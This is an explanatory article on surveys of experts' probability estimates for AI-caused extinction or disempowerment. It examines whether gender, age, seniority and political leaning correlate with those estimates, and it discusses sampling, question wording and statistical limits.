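# How gender, age, politics, technology optimism and trust relate to experts' estimates of AI catastrophe

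## Which experts and forecasters have been asked, and what is known about them?

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) give estimates ranging from well below 1% to above 50% for the probability that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently take control from humans. In conversation, this probability is often called p(doom). Over the past decade, researchers have collected such estimates from authors of machine-learning papers, economists, policy staff and people with strong records in forecasting contests.

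Most of the argument over these figures concerns the technology, but the figures may also vary with the respondent's gender, age, political orientation, general optimism about technology, or trust in governments and companies. A trait that tends to go with higher or lower figures is a correlate of them, whether or not it causes the difference. Finding correlates requires collecting the figure and the trait from the same people, which surveys of experts have seldom done. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) observed that online debate had turned tribal, while no systematic study had explored the pattern of beliefs behind it.

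### What the number refers to

A catastrophe estimate is the probability a person gives that AI will cause human extinction, mass death or permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control over their future. The estimate is hard to interpret without knowing the exact outcome, the deadline and any conditions, such as an assumption about how fast AI improves.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked it about catastrophe in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The questions concerned a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years.

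In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. If progress by 2030 is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the medians rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a fivefold increase, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 estimate rises more than twelvefold.

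Each set of figures assumes one scenario, so a forecaster making an overall estimate has to weight each scenario's figure by the probability of that scenario. Someone who accepted the two medians for 2100 and thought rapid progress 30% likely and slow progress 70% likely would estimate 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still report different overall estimates, because one expects faster progress.

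The outcome being asked about matters even more. In the same wave, the institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people selected for unusual accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 35% among the public. The medians for one expert panel in one survey therefore ranged from 0.08% to 62%, and a journalist could report any of them as the risk from AI.

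The format of a question can also change the answer greatly. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI in different ways, and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart. The graduates who had first seen example odds for various unlikely events gave far lower figures. Experts are more used to numbers, so their answers may vary less with the format, but a busy researcher's estimate of 5% is still not a precise measurement.

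### Why the average is three times the middle answer

The most cited figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it contacted every researcher it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Of the respondents, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

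Both figures are correct. The median is the middle answer when all answers are sorted, while the mean is the sum divided by the number of people. Suppose seven researchers answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17%. If the highest answer rises from 70% to 99%, the median stays at 5% and the mean rises to about 21%. Because probabilities cannot fall below zero, a group whose typical answer is low can only have outliers on the high side, and these pull the mean up.

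Answers in the real data varied widely, with the middle half spanning 19 percentage points. Since the median was 5%, the upper quartile was between 19% and 24%, so about a quarter of respondents put the chance at roughly one in five or higher.

AI Impacts randomly assigned other respondents to one of two other wordings. Among the 655 people asked about the same outcome within the next 100 years, the median was again 5% and the mean was 14.4%, so the deadline made little difference. Among the 661 people asked about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control future AI systems, the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. These estimates should not be higher than those for the broader question, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction. The most likely explanation is that describing a mechanism makes an outcome easier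 to imagine. A five-point gap between two groups of experts is thus no larger than the gap that a change of wording produced in one population.

The choice between mean and median matters when comparing men with women or left with right. A trait that goes with extreme answers will shift a group's mean but may not change its median. In the AI Impacts survey, all respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A similar pattern appeared there between 2022 and 2023, when the mean for that worst category fell from 14% to 9% and the median stayed at 5%. Medians can also exaggerate a small shift of opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a group's median can jump from 5% straight to 10%.

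### The figures by group

The table lists the main medians, including those from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which Karger and colleagues had experts and superforecasters estimate the same risks. The XPT medians appear in the 2025 journal version of the AI Impacts paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Who answered | Year | Outcome, deadline and condition | Median |
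|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors (1,321) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment; no deadline | 5% |
| AI authors (655) | 2023 | Same outcome, within 100 years | 5% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, given slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Same outcome and deadline, given rapid progress | 10% |
| AI safety leaders (59) | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
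| AI experts in the XPT | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the XPT (88) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The highest figure, 25%, comes from people who attended a 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 in the table answered in February 2026 and agreed to share their answers publicly. Their mean was 34%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so AI's share of the 25% has to be inferred. The median LEAP expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid. If the safety leaders split their figure the same way, AI would account for about 17 of the 25 percentage points, and probably more, because permanent disempowerment is hard to picture without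 AI.

Even 17% is far above what AI authors in general estimate, at least partly because people who think the risk is negligible seldom choose careers reducing it. A similar but weaker pattern appears among the AI authors. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the question may raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried may think about it more.

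The XPT figures date from 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' 3% runs from 0.49% to 10%. The experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk together numbered only 59. Another 15 people, who study existential risk in general, gave a median of 4.75%. The superforecasters' interval, 0.10% to 0.75%, is lower and much narrower. Superforecasters therefore worried less about extinction than the specialists did in 2022, and this result is the source of the common remark that good forecasters worry less about AI. In the 2026 LEAP wave, however, superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts for the smaller harm event, 70% compared with 62%, so the ranking of two groups on one outcome may not hold for another.

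More recently, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 international experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions". Killing millions is a far lower threshold than killing 10% of humanity, and AI could gain a dangerous capability without anyone dying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) adds that the experts judged every one of the 24 risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. Much of the gap between these figures and LEAP's 0.08% to 1% by 2030 must come from differences in definition.

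Other well-publicised surveys contain no probability at all in their headline results:

- Tech Brew (2025) covered a University College London poll of more than 4,200 AI researchers. In it 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw a balance and 9% saw more risks.
- In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, an account of a 2026 survey of American national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 61% put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own limit for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Two people could both fall in that 61% with limits of 1% and 40%.
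- Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, wrote about a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, a preference about policy.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. A researcher's overall view of AI therefore cannot be used as a substitute for their estimate of catastrophe.

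### Who is in the samples

The surveys define experts differently. AI Impacts includes anyone with a recent paper at one of the six venues, which takes in doctoral students and excludes most people in policy. LEAP uses a broader definition. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. That mix may matter less than one would expect, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences in belief between the four professions. However, this summary covers the panel's early forecasts about AI progress and predates the catastrophe questions of wave 9.

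The best information on gender comes from AI Impacts, but it is limited. The team took random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, and guessed each person's gender from public data. Only around one in ten was a woman. Women were also less likely to respond, at 66% of the base rate. These figures imply that any finding from the survey about gender and risk rests on the answers of only about 25 to 40 women, which is very few given how widely answers to this question vary.

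Age is even harder to establish. Grace and colleagues published no ages, but they found that the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. This suggests a young sample, since many people who publish at these conferences are students or recent graduates, although a physicist who moved into machine learning at 50 could have the same five years of experience as a graduate student of 28. The respondents to the IST survey were evidently older. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that nearly a quarter had served in government for 20 years or more, and one for 42.

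The published summaries for LEAP's wave 9 and for the safety leaders do not include gender or age. Most members of these groups are probably men, but that is a guess based on the make-up of the field.

People who answer a survey may also differ from those who do not. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%. It got fewer replies than expected from women, industry researchers (61% of the base rate), people with at least 1,000 citations (69%) and people in Asia (84%). The shortage of Asian respondents probably lowers the overall result a little, because those who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for Europe and North America.

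Some people may also decline to take part because of their opinions about AI. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics declined, the published median is too high.

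AI Impacts' *FAQ* deals fairly well with part of the concern about who chose to respond. The invitation did not mention risk, only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so the figure was not created by AI safety enthusiasts. This check cannot account for people who declined because they were not worried. The only evidence about them is indirect, from a tiny informal AI Impacts poll suggesting that something like a tenth of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions. For comparison, AI Impacts puts the response rate of the larger University College London poll at 4%.

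### Which traits the surveys recorded

The next table compares four surveys on the traits of interest. A dash means the survey's published account gives neither the trait nor a risk figure broken down by it. The XPT row is based on the short summary by Grace and colleagues, so a dash there is weaker evidence than a dash in another row.

| Survey | Gender | Age or seniority | Politics | Technology optimism | Institutional trust | Risk figures published by |
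|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Guessed for a sample; a tendency described, no risk figure | Years in field, citations, PhD start year; no risk figure | – | – | – | Region, sector, prior thought |
| LEAP wave 9, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | Expert, superforecaster or public |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | Expected date of human-level AI |
| XPT, 2022 | – | – | – | – | – | Field of expertise |

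Three columns are empty because none of these accounts links a catastrophe estimate to an expert's politics, general view of technology or trust in institutions. The accounts include more information on gender, but no median estimate for women that could be compared with one for men.

Technology optimism has to be measured with a separate question about technology in general. AI Impacts did ask respondents for the probability that advanced AI will turn out extremely well, but the probabilities they gave to the five possible outcomes had to add up to 100%. A respondent who gave more to the extremely good outcome had less left for the others, so some negative relation to the extremely bad outcome follows from arithmetic alone.

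The available breakdowns reflect the interests of the people who ran the surveys. For instance, the organisers of the safety leaders' survey compared risk with timelines and found a weak correlation of −0.25. Those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risk. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 with nearly the same questions, but its undated FAQ lists the results only as "coming soon".

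## Do gender and age predict the risk figures experts give?

The most direct evidence on gender is one sentence in an appendix to the paper on the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues checked whether respondents' traits were related to their forecasts of when machines would outperform humans at every task, or of how good or bad this would be for humanity. Most traits made little difference, but "female respondents generally expected less extreme positive or negative outcomes". The appendix gives no mean or median for women, so the size of the difference is unknown.

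This seems to conflict with Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which found that women who work on AI were much less positive about it than men. Both findings can be true, because a person can be gloomier about AI in general and still think extinction less likely.

### What the AI Impacts finding implies about extinction

The finding is about a question that asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run effects of such machines. Respondents who expected less extreme outcomes put less on the two end categories and more on the three in between. The mean for the extremely bad category was 9% across all respondents, so the mean for women was probably lower.

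Indecision would not produce this pattern. A respondent with no idea what to expect might split the 100% evenly across the five categories, but that would put 20% on extremely bad outcomes, more than twice the average. Women must have put more probability on the middle categories than men did.

Grace and colleagues compare women's and men's answers on the five-outcome question and the arrival date of human-level machines, but not on the three separate extinction questions, so whether women also gave lower figures for extinction has to be inferred. There is some reason to expect the same pattern. The median for the extremely bad category was 5%, the same as for two of the three extinction wordings, and Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the probability in that category stood for extinction or permanent disempowerment. However, the extinction questions asked for a single number, so a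 preference for the middle of a five-part scale may matter less there. The means for those questions were also higher, at 14% to 19%.

If women did give lower extinction figures, the difference might appear only in the mean, because fewer very high answers need not move the median. The sample is also too small to settle the matter, with only about 37 women among the 369 respondents whose gender the team guessed. Each respondent got only one of the three extinction questions, and about half got the version with no deadline. A comparison on that version would rest on about 18 women and 166 men. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the standard error of the gap between the two means is

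√(23²/18 + 23²/166) ≈ 5.7 points,

and the 95% margin is about 11 points in either direction. The mean for the whole sample was only 16.2%, so even a real gap of five points would usually go undetected. If someone established the gender of all 1,321 people who answered that version, the margin would fall to about four points.

Gender has little effect on the survey's overall result because so few of the researchers contacted were women, as AI Impacts points out in its FAQ. If women had responded at the same rate as men, their share of respondents would have risen from 10% to about 14%. If women's mean for the extremely bad category was 5% and men's was 9.4%, that change would have lowered the overall mean by 0.2 percentage points.

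### Women in AI are less positive about its effects

Pew Research Center's comparison of men and women includes far more women than the AI Impacts sample, which had about 37. Pew listed 8,377 people in the United States who had published or presented at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 completed the survey, a response rate of 12%. All confirmed that they lived in the US and that their work or research related to AI.

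The conferences were more varied than the six venues that AI Impacts used. They included NeurIPS and the AAAI conference, which AI Impacts also used, along with business expos, government policy meetings and conferences on fairness and ethics. Of the respondents, 74% (about 750) were men and 21% (about 213) were women. Pew Research Center did not weight the answers because nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the profession, so the results describe only the people who replied.

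The table shows the main differences. The figures on trust and on particular sectors come from *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, a chapter of the same Pew Research Center study.

| Answer | Men in AI | Women in AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 63% | 36% |
| It will be equally positive and negative | 19% | 36% |
| It will be negative | 12% | 23% |
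| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally | 81% | 64% |
| AI is more likely to harm them personally | 12% | 23% |
| They will one day trust AI with important decisions | 58% | 30% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 89% | 72% |
| AI will have a positive effect on school education | 68% | 42% |
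| AI will have a positive effect on the environment | 43% | 18% |

The gap in the first row is 27 points, with a 95% margin of about seven points at these sample sizes, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Women who work on AI were still more positive than men in the general public, of whom 22% expected a good effect.

Most of the women who did not expect a positive effect expected a mixed one. The equal-mix answer was 17 points more common among women than men, and the negative answer 11 points more common. This partly resembles the AI Impacts result, since women favoured the middle of the scale in both surveys. But Pew Research Center combined "very positive" with "somewhat positive" in its published tables, and did the same for the negative answers, so the tables don't show whether women avoided the most extreme options.

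Differences in employer could not account for the 27-point gap between men and women. Among experts at private companies, 63% expected a positive effect, compared with 55% at universities, so even if every man worked in industry and every woman at a university, employer would explain only eight points of the gap. Age explains even less, since the youngest and oldest groups were only three points apart on this question.

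Research topic is a more plausible explanation for the gender gap. People who study fairness or ethics spend much of their time on the ways AI fails, so if women are more common at conferences on those subjects, research topic may explain part of the gap. Pew Research Center's tables break down experts' answers by gender, age and employer but not by conference, so nobody can check this from the published figures.

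According to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, women working in AI were more worried than men in the field about misuse of personal data, bias in AI decisions, and people getting inaccurate information. These were some of the largest differences between the two groups. Women were also somewhat more worried about a loss of human connection (45% compared with 35%). Women and men were about equally worried about job losses and AI being used to impersonate people.

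Some of the widest gender gaps are on harms that are already happening, such as the spread of false information and the misuse of personal data. A researcher can be certain that AI will cause both, be extremely worried about them, and still put the chance of human extinction at 0.1%. These gaps are therefore weak evidence that men and women differ in their estimates of catastrophe.

In a question closer to catastrophic risk, Pew Research Center asked experts whether AI would cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years, and 20% thought it likely while 46% thought it unlikely. Pew's chapter does not split these answers by gender. Even a split would be hard to interpret, because "major harm" could mean anything from widespread fraud to mass death.

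### Agreeing that a catastrophe is possible

An earlier survey did ask about catastrophe and report the answers by gender. In mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked respondents whether they agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Overall, 36% agreed, compared with 46% of women. If about a quarter of the respondents were women, about 33% of everyone else agreed.

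This can be consistent with the AI Impacts finding that more women than men accepted that something terrible could happen. Agreeing that an event is plausible only shows that a person's probability is above their own threshold for plausibility. One researcher may call a 1% chance plausible, while another may use the word only for chances above 20%. The answers also don't show how far above the threshold a person's probability is.

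A group can therefore agree more often that catastrophe is plausible and still give a lower average probability. For example, five of ten women might put the chance of catastrophe at 4% and three of ten men might put it at 40%, with everyone else at zero. If only those who give a figure above zero agree that catastrophe is plausible, half of the women agree, compared with 30% of the men. But the women's mean probability is 2% and the men's is 12%.

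These numbers are invented and show only that the two results are compatible. A simpler possibility is that the surveys reached different people, since NLP researchers are one part of the population that AI Impacts contacted. Much also happened in AI between mid-2022 and October 2023, so the 2022 figure is best treated as historical.

The 2026 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland might have been more useful, because its 272 experts judged how likely AI risks were to have catastrophic outcomes. But Axios and Noetel reported results only for the whole panel, which don't show whether men and women differed. It was also a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. People tend to move towards the group's answers, which would shrink any gap between men and women by the final round, so a breakdown of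 the first round would be more informative.

### Why more worry can go with a lower probability

These surveys used three measures: a rating of worry or general outlook, agreement with a statement, and a numerical probability. Worry is the hardest to interpret because it depends on both how likely people think an outcome is and how bad they think it would be. In another question, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues point out that the answers don't show whether people rated a scenario highly because they thought it disastrous or because they thought it likely.

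The following example uses the five outcomes from the AI Impacts question. Everyone in group A gives the first set of probabilities, and everyone in group B gives the second.

| Long-run effect of human-level AI | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 8% |
| On balance good | 35% | 22% |
| Neutral | 20% | 30% |
| On balance bad | 12% | 33% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 13% | 7% |
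| **Any bad outcome** | **25%** | **40%** |

Group B is more pessimistic than group A overall, but it puts a lower probability on the worst outcome (7%, compared with 13%). It gives a 40% chance that AI turns out badly, compared with 25% for group A, and thinks a bad outcome is more likely than a good one. If each outcome is scored from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad, the expected score is +0.37 for group A and −0.09 for group B. Group B would answer much more negatively if a survey asked whether AI's effect would be positive or negative.

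Group A expects AI to change the world enormously, for better or worse. Group B expects ordinary problems, such as biased decisions, false information and concentrated wealth, to build up steadily, and is less likely to expect either paradise or extinction. Many real researchers answer like group A. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, and that many who gave bad outcomes a high probability did the same for good ones.

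The AI Impacts and Pew Research Center findings are compatible if women in AI are more like group B and men more like group A. This is plausible, but neither survey tests it. A test would ask the same people to rate their worry and answer a question about catastrophe, then report both results by gender. Until then, differences between the samples remain a serious alternative explanation. AI Impacts surveyed researchers around the world who publish at technical venues, whereas Pew surveyed people in the US, including presenters at business and ethics events. The surveys also covered different periods, with Pew asking about the next 20 years and AI Impacts about the long run after machines surpass humans.

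A headline such as "women in AI are more worried" is no basis for guessing a woman's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe. The little evidence on probabilities suggests that women are, if anything, slightly less likely than men to give very high figures.

### Older and younger experts answer much alike

Pew Research Center again provides the best age breakdown. Of its experts, 40% were under 30, 39% were 30 to 44, 15% were 45 or older, and 6% did not give an age.

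| Answer | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 57% | 56% | 54% |
| It will be equally positive and negative | 21% | 23% | 26% |
| It will be negative | 16% | 16% | 13% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 48% | 49% | 44% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 35% | 36% | 48% |
| More concerned than excited | 17% | 16% | 8% |
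| AI is more likely to harm them personally | 13% | 17% | 13% |

Expectations for the next 20 years hardly change with age. The one notable difference is that only 8% of the oldest group were more concerned than excited, about half the share in the younger groups. The oldest group was also slightly less likely to be mainly excited, and nearly half of it chose the balanced answer. But only about 150 people were aged 45 or over, and comparing three age groups on many questions will produce a few differences by chance. The table gives little reason to think that older experts are much more or much less alarmed.

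None of these questions asked for a probability of catastrophe, though the AI Impacts survey did. That survey has no published breakdown by age, but it has one by seniority, which shows the share of researchers who gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

| Group in the 2023 AI Impacts survey | Gave at least 5% to "extremely bad" |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
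| Started a PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |

Researchers with 20 years in their field were about ten percentage points less likely than respondents in general to give the worst outcome a 5% chance. The difference is modest, if it is real, and the table doesn't include group sizes. If the most experienced group had 100 people, the margin of error on its 48% would be about ten points either way, as large as the difference. The groups also overlap, because people with 20 years in a field are also counted in the 10-year and 5-year groups. This makes the trend look smoother than it would if each person appeared in only one group.

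PhD start year is probably the closest stand-in for age. People who began a PhD by 2003 would usually have been in their forties or older in 2023, and 54.7% of them gave a risk of at least 5%, only three percentage points below the overall figure. If age itself made people less worried, the gap should be larger. Time spent on one subject may matter more than age, since the trend for years in the field is stronger, but the figures are too imprecise to be sure.

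Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, so expecting it later does not seem to explain why veterans are less worried. Another possible explanation is where people studied, since researchers educated in Asia gave higher extinction estimates. If newcomers are more often educated in Asia, part of any gap between them and veterans reflects where they studied.

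The published accounts of the other surveys described earlier don't break down catastrophe estimates by age.

### Why one survey cannot isolate the effect of age

Even a survey that recorded everyone's exact age would leave its meaning unclear. A 65-year-old researcher differs from a 30-year-old in at least three ways that could affect a catastrophe estimate:

- **Age.** People may become more or less cautious as they get older, and they may think differently about events they will not live to see.
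- **Generation.** Someone who trained in the 1980s saw bold promises about AI fail and funding dry up. Someone who trained after 2015 has seen almost nothing but rapid progress.
- **Experience.** Decades of work on AI systems may teach a person how hard they are to build, or how hard they are to control.

A survey taken in a single year cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of generation. Everyone who was 60 in 2023 was born in 1962 or 1963, so a 60-year-old's answer could reflect either their age or their generation. Researchers can separate the effect of age from that of years in the field only by looking at people who entered the field early or late, and those people may be unusual in other ways.

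Repeating the survey helps less than one might expect. AI Impacts has run its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions, so in principle researchers could follow one generation as it ages. But the year of the survey then becomes a third influence, because events such as the release of ChatGPT may change everyone's view at once. Suppose a person's estimate depends on all three:

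estimate = a × age + b × birth year + c × survey year

Age always equals survey year minus birth year, so adding the same amount to a and b and subtracting it from c leaves every predicted estimate unchanged. This means very different explanations can fit the data equally well. For example, estimates might rise by 0.2 points with each year of a person's age, or they might be 0.2 points lower for each later year of birth and rise by 0.2 points with each calendar year. Demographers call this the age–period–cohort problem. More data of the same kind do not solve it, so researchers have to add an assumption from outside the data, such as that age, birth year or survey year has no effect.

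There is also a selection effect, because the older researchers in the AI Impacts survey are those who stayed active for decades, and those who left the field are missing. If worried researchers are more likely to quit or move into policy, those who remain will be less worried on average than their generation as a whole.

### Famous warnings do not reveal the average

Neither gender nor generation explains why Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree about the danger of AI. All three are men of similar standing in the same field, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of work. Hinton, born in 1947, and Bengio, born in 1964, are two of the most cited researchers in AI, and both have warned that it could lead to human extinction. LeCun, born in 1960, has repeatedly dismissed such warnings. Some people take Hinton's and Bengio's warnings as a sign that older experts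 are more afraid, or that experience leads to fear, but LeCun's age lies between theirs.

Prominent young people who warn of extinction are also weak evidence of how age relates to risk estimates. People get into the news because they are famous and say something striking, so they are a poor sample of any age group.

Suppose there are 1,000 older researchers, of whom 100 are famous, and 9,000 younger ones, of whom 90 are famous. In both age groups, one in ten researchers believes that AI is likely to cause extinction, and the rate is the same among the famous ones. That makes 100 older believers and 900 younger ones. But if journalists interview only famous researchers, they will find ten older believers and nine younger ones. Readers would conclude that most believers are older, when nine out of ten are younger and the view is equally common in both groups.

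## Do left-leaning and right-leaning experts give different figures?

Nobody has published experts' estimates of AI catastrophe broken down by political position. The closest evidence, from surveys that recorded AI researchers' politics alongside their opinions about AI, suggests that conservative researchers see slightly less risk to society, but it doesn't cover the probability of extinction.

### Most AI researchers are left of centre

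The best measure of AI researchers' politics comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025). In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults whether AI could ever have experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. The researchers had all published in 2022 at the six venues AI Impacts used for its survey, so the two surveys sampled much the same population. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, but it revealed only that the survey was about AI, so the topic of machine consciousness is unlikely to have determined who replied.

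Both groups placed themselves on a left–right scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

| Position on the scale | AI researchers (459) | US public (742) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 31% | 28% |
| 3–4 | 39% | 16% |
| 5 (midpoint) | 14% | 18% |
| 6–7 | 14% | 18% |
| 8–10 | 3% | 19% |

Of the researchers, 69.5% were left of the midpoint and 16.1% right of it, compared with 44.3% and 37.3% of the public. Researchers were about as likely as the public to be strongly left-wing, but much more likely to be moderately left-wing and much less likely to be strongly right-wing. Only 12 researchers were strongly right-wing, which is too few to learn much about that group. The narrower range of views also tends to make any correlation with politics look weaker than it would in a more varied group.

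Some researchers may have preferred not to reveal their politics. 502 researchers answered the question about gender but only 459 answered the one about politics, a much bigger drop than among the public (753 to 742). But even if the 43 missing researchers were all right of the midpoint, the right-leaning share would be only 23%.

The comparison with the public is also inexact because people in different countries mean different things by left and right. About 45% of the researchers lived in North America, 33% in Europe and 18% in Asia. A European who chooses 5 might count as left-wing in the United States.

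### What the regressions tested

Dreksler and colleagues used regressions to check whether respondents' traits predicted their answers. Each regression had the same five predictors: age, gender, religiosity (from 1 to 7), position on the left–right scale, and how often the person used generative AI such as ChatGPT. The regression estimates the link between each predictor and an answer while holding the other four constant. This is called an adjusted association.

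The outcomes fell into five groups. The table lists the significant political links that Dreksler and colleagues describe in their text, which covers only some of the significant results.

| Outcome | Researchers further to the right | Public further to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI with subjective experience is 50% likely | No significant link | No significant link |
| Whose expertise matters in judging whether an AI has such experience | More weight on policymakers and the public | Less weight on neuroscientists and psychologists, moral philosophers and philosophers of mind |
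| Rights and protections for such AI | Slightly less support for legal protection and personal care | Less support for both, and for "computing rights" such as access to energy |
| Whose welfare society should protect | More support for businesses, less for AI with subjective experience | Same directions, with a weaker link for businesses |
| Governance of such AI | None described | Less support for regulation now, more for no regulation at all |

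Of these outcomes, the forecasts are the most similar to a catastrophe estimate, because they also concern an uncertain future event. Among researchers, only the use of generative AI predicted them. Researchers who used it more than once a day gave a median of 2043 for the year when AI with subjective experience becomes 50% likely, compared with 2088 for those who had tried it once or twice and stopped.

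The lack of a political link is weak evidence that politics makes no difference. Some respondents gave dates for conscious AI that were centuries or even millennia away, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that such outliers distort the coefficient for AI use. The outliers also make it harder to detect a modest difference between left and right. Nor do these dates measure expectations of catastrophe, since a researcher who expects conscious AI by 2043 may think it will be harmless.

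The significant results also need caution, because Dreksler and colleagues ran many tests without correcting for their number. If they ran a separate regression for each item in the five groups, there were 38 political coefficients for researchers, and about two would be significant at the 5% threshold by chance. They describe six significant coefficients in the text, so some of the links are probably real, but there is no way to tell which.

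Such findings can be odd. For example, female researchers were more likely than male researchers to want governments to regulate conscious AI now, but also more likely to want them never to regulate it. The sample had only 52 women, and each respondent saw a random half of the governance statements.

Two of the political results suggest that findings about the public may not apply to experts. Right-leaning members of the public gave less weight to almost every group's expertise, whereas right-leaning researchers gave more weight to policymakers and ordinary people. Political leaning also predicted support for regulation among the public, but the text describes no such link among researchers.

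### A question about danger to humanity

The survey did include one statement about danger, that conscious AI would pose a greater danger to humanity than AI with no experiences of its own. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed, compared with 59% and 14% of the public. Dreksler and colleagues mention no political link for this statement in either group.

Even a clear political link would be weak evidence that left-leaning and right-leaning experts give different catastrophe estimates, because the statement compares the risk from conscious AI with the risk from ordinary AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% for ordinary AI and 0.02% for conscious AI should agree with it, while someone who puts both at 50% should disagree, despite being far more worried about extinction.

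The sample was also small, with only 241 researchers rating the statement. If their politics matched those of the full sample, fewer than 40 were right of the midpoint. A simple comparison between left-leaning and right-leaning researchers would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 points on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). To be noticeable, a political gap would have to be nearly as large as the 0.47-point gap between researchers and the public.

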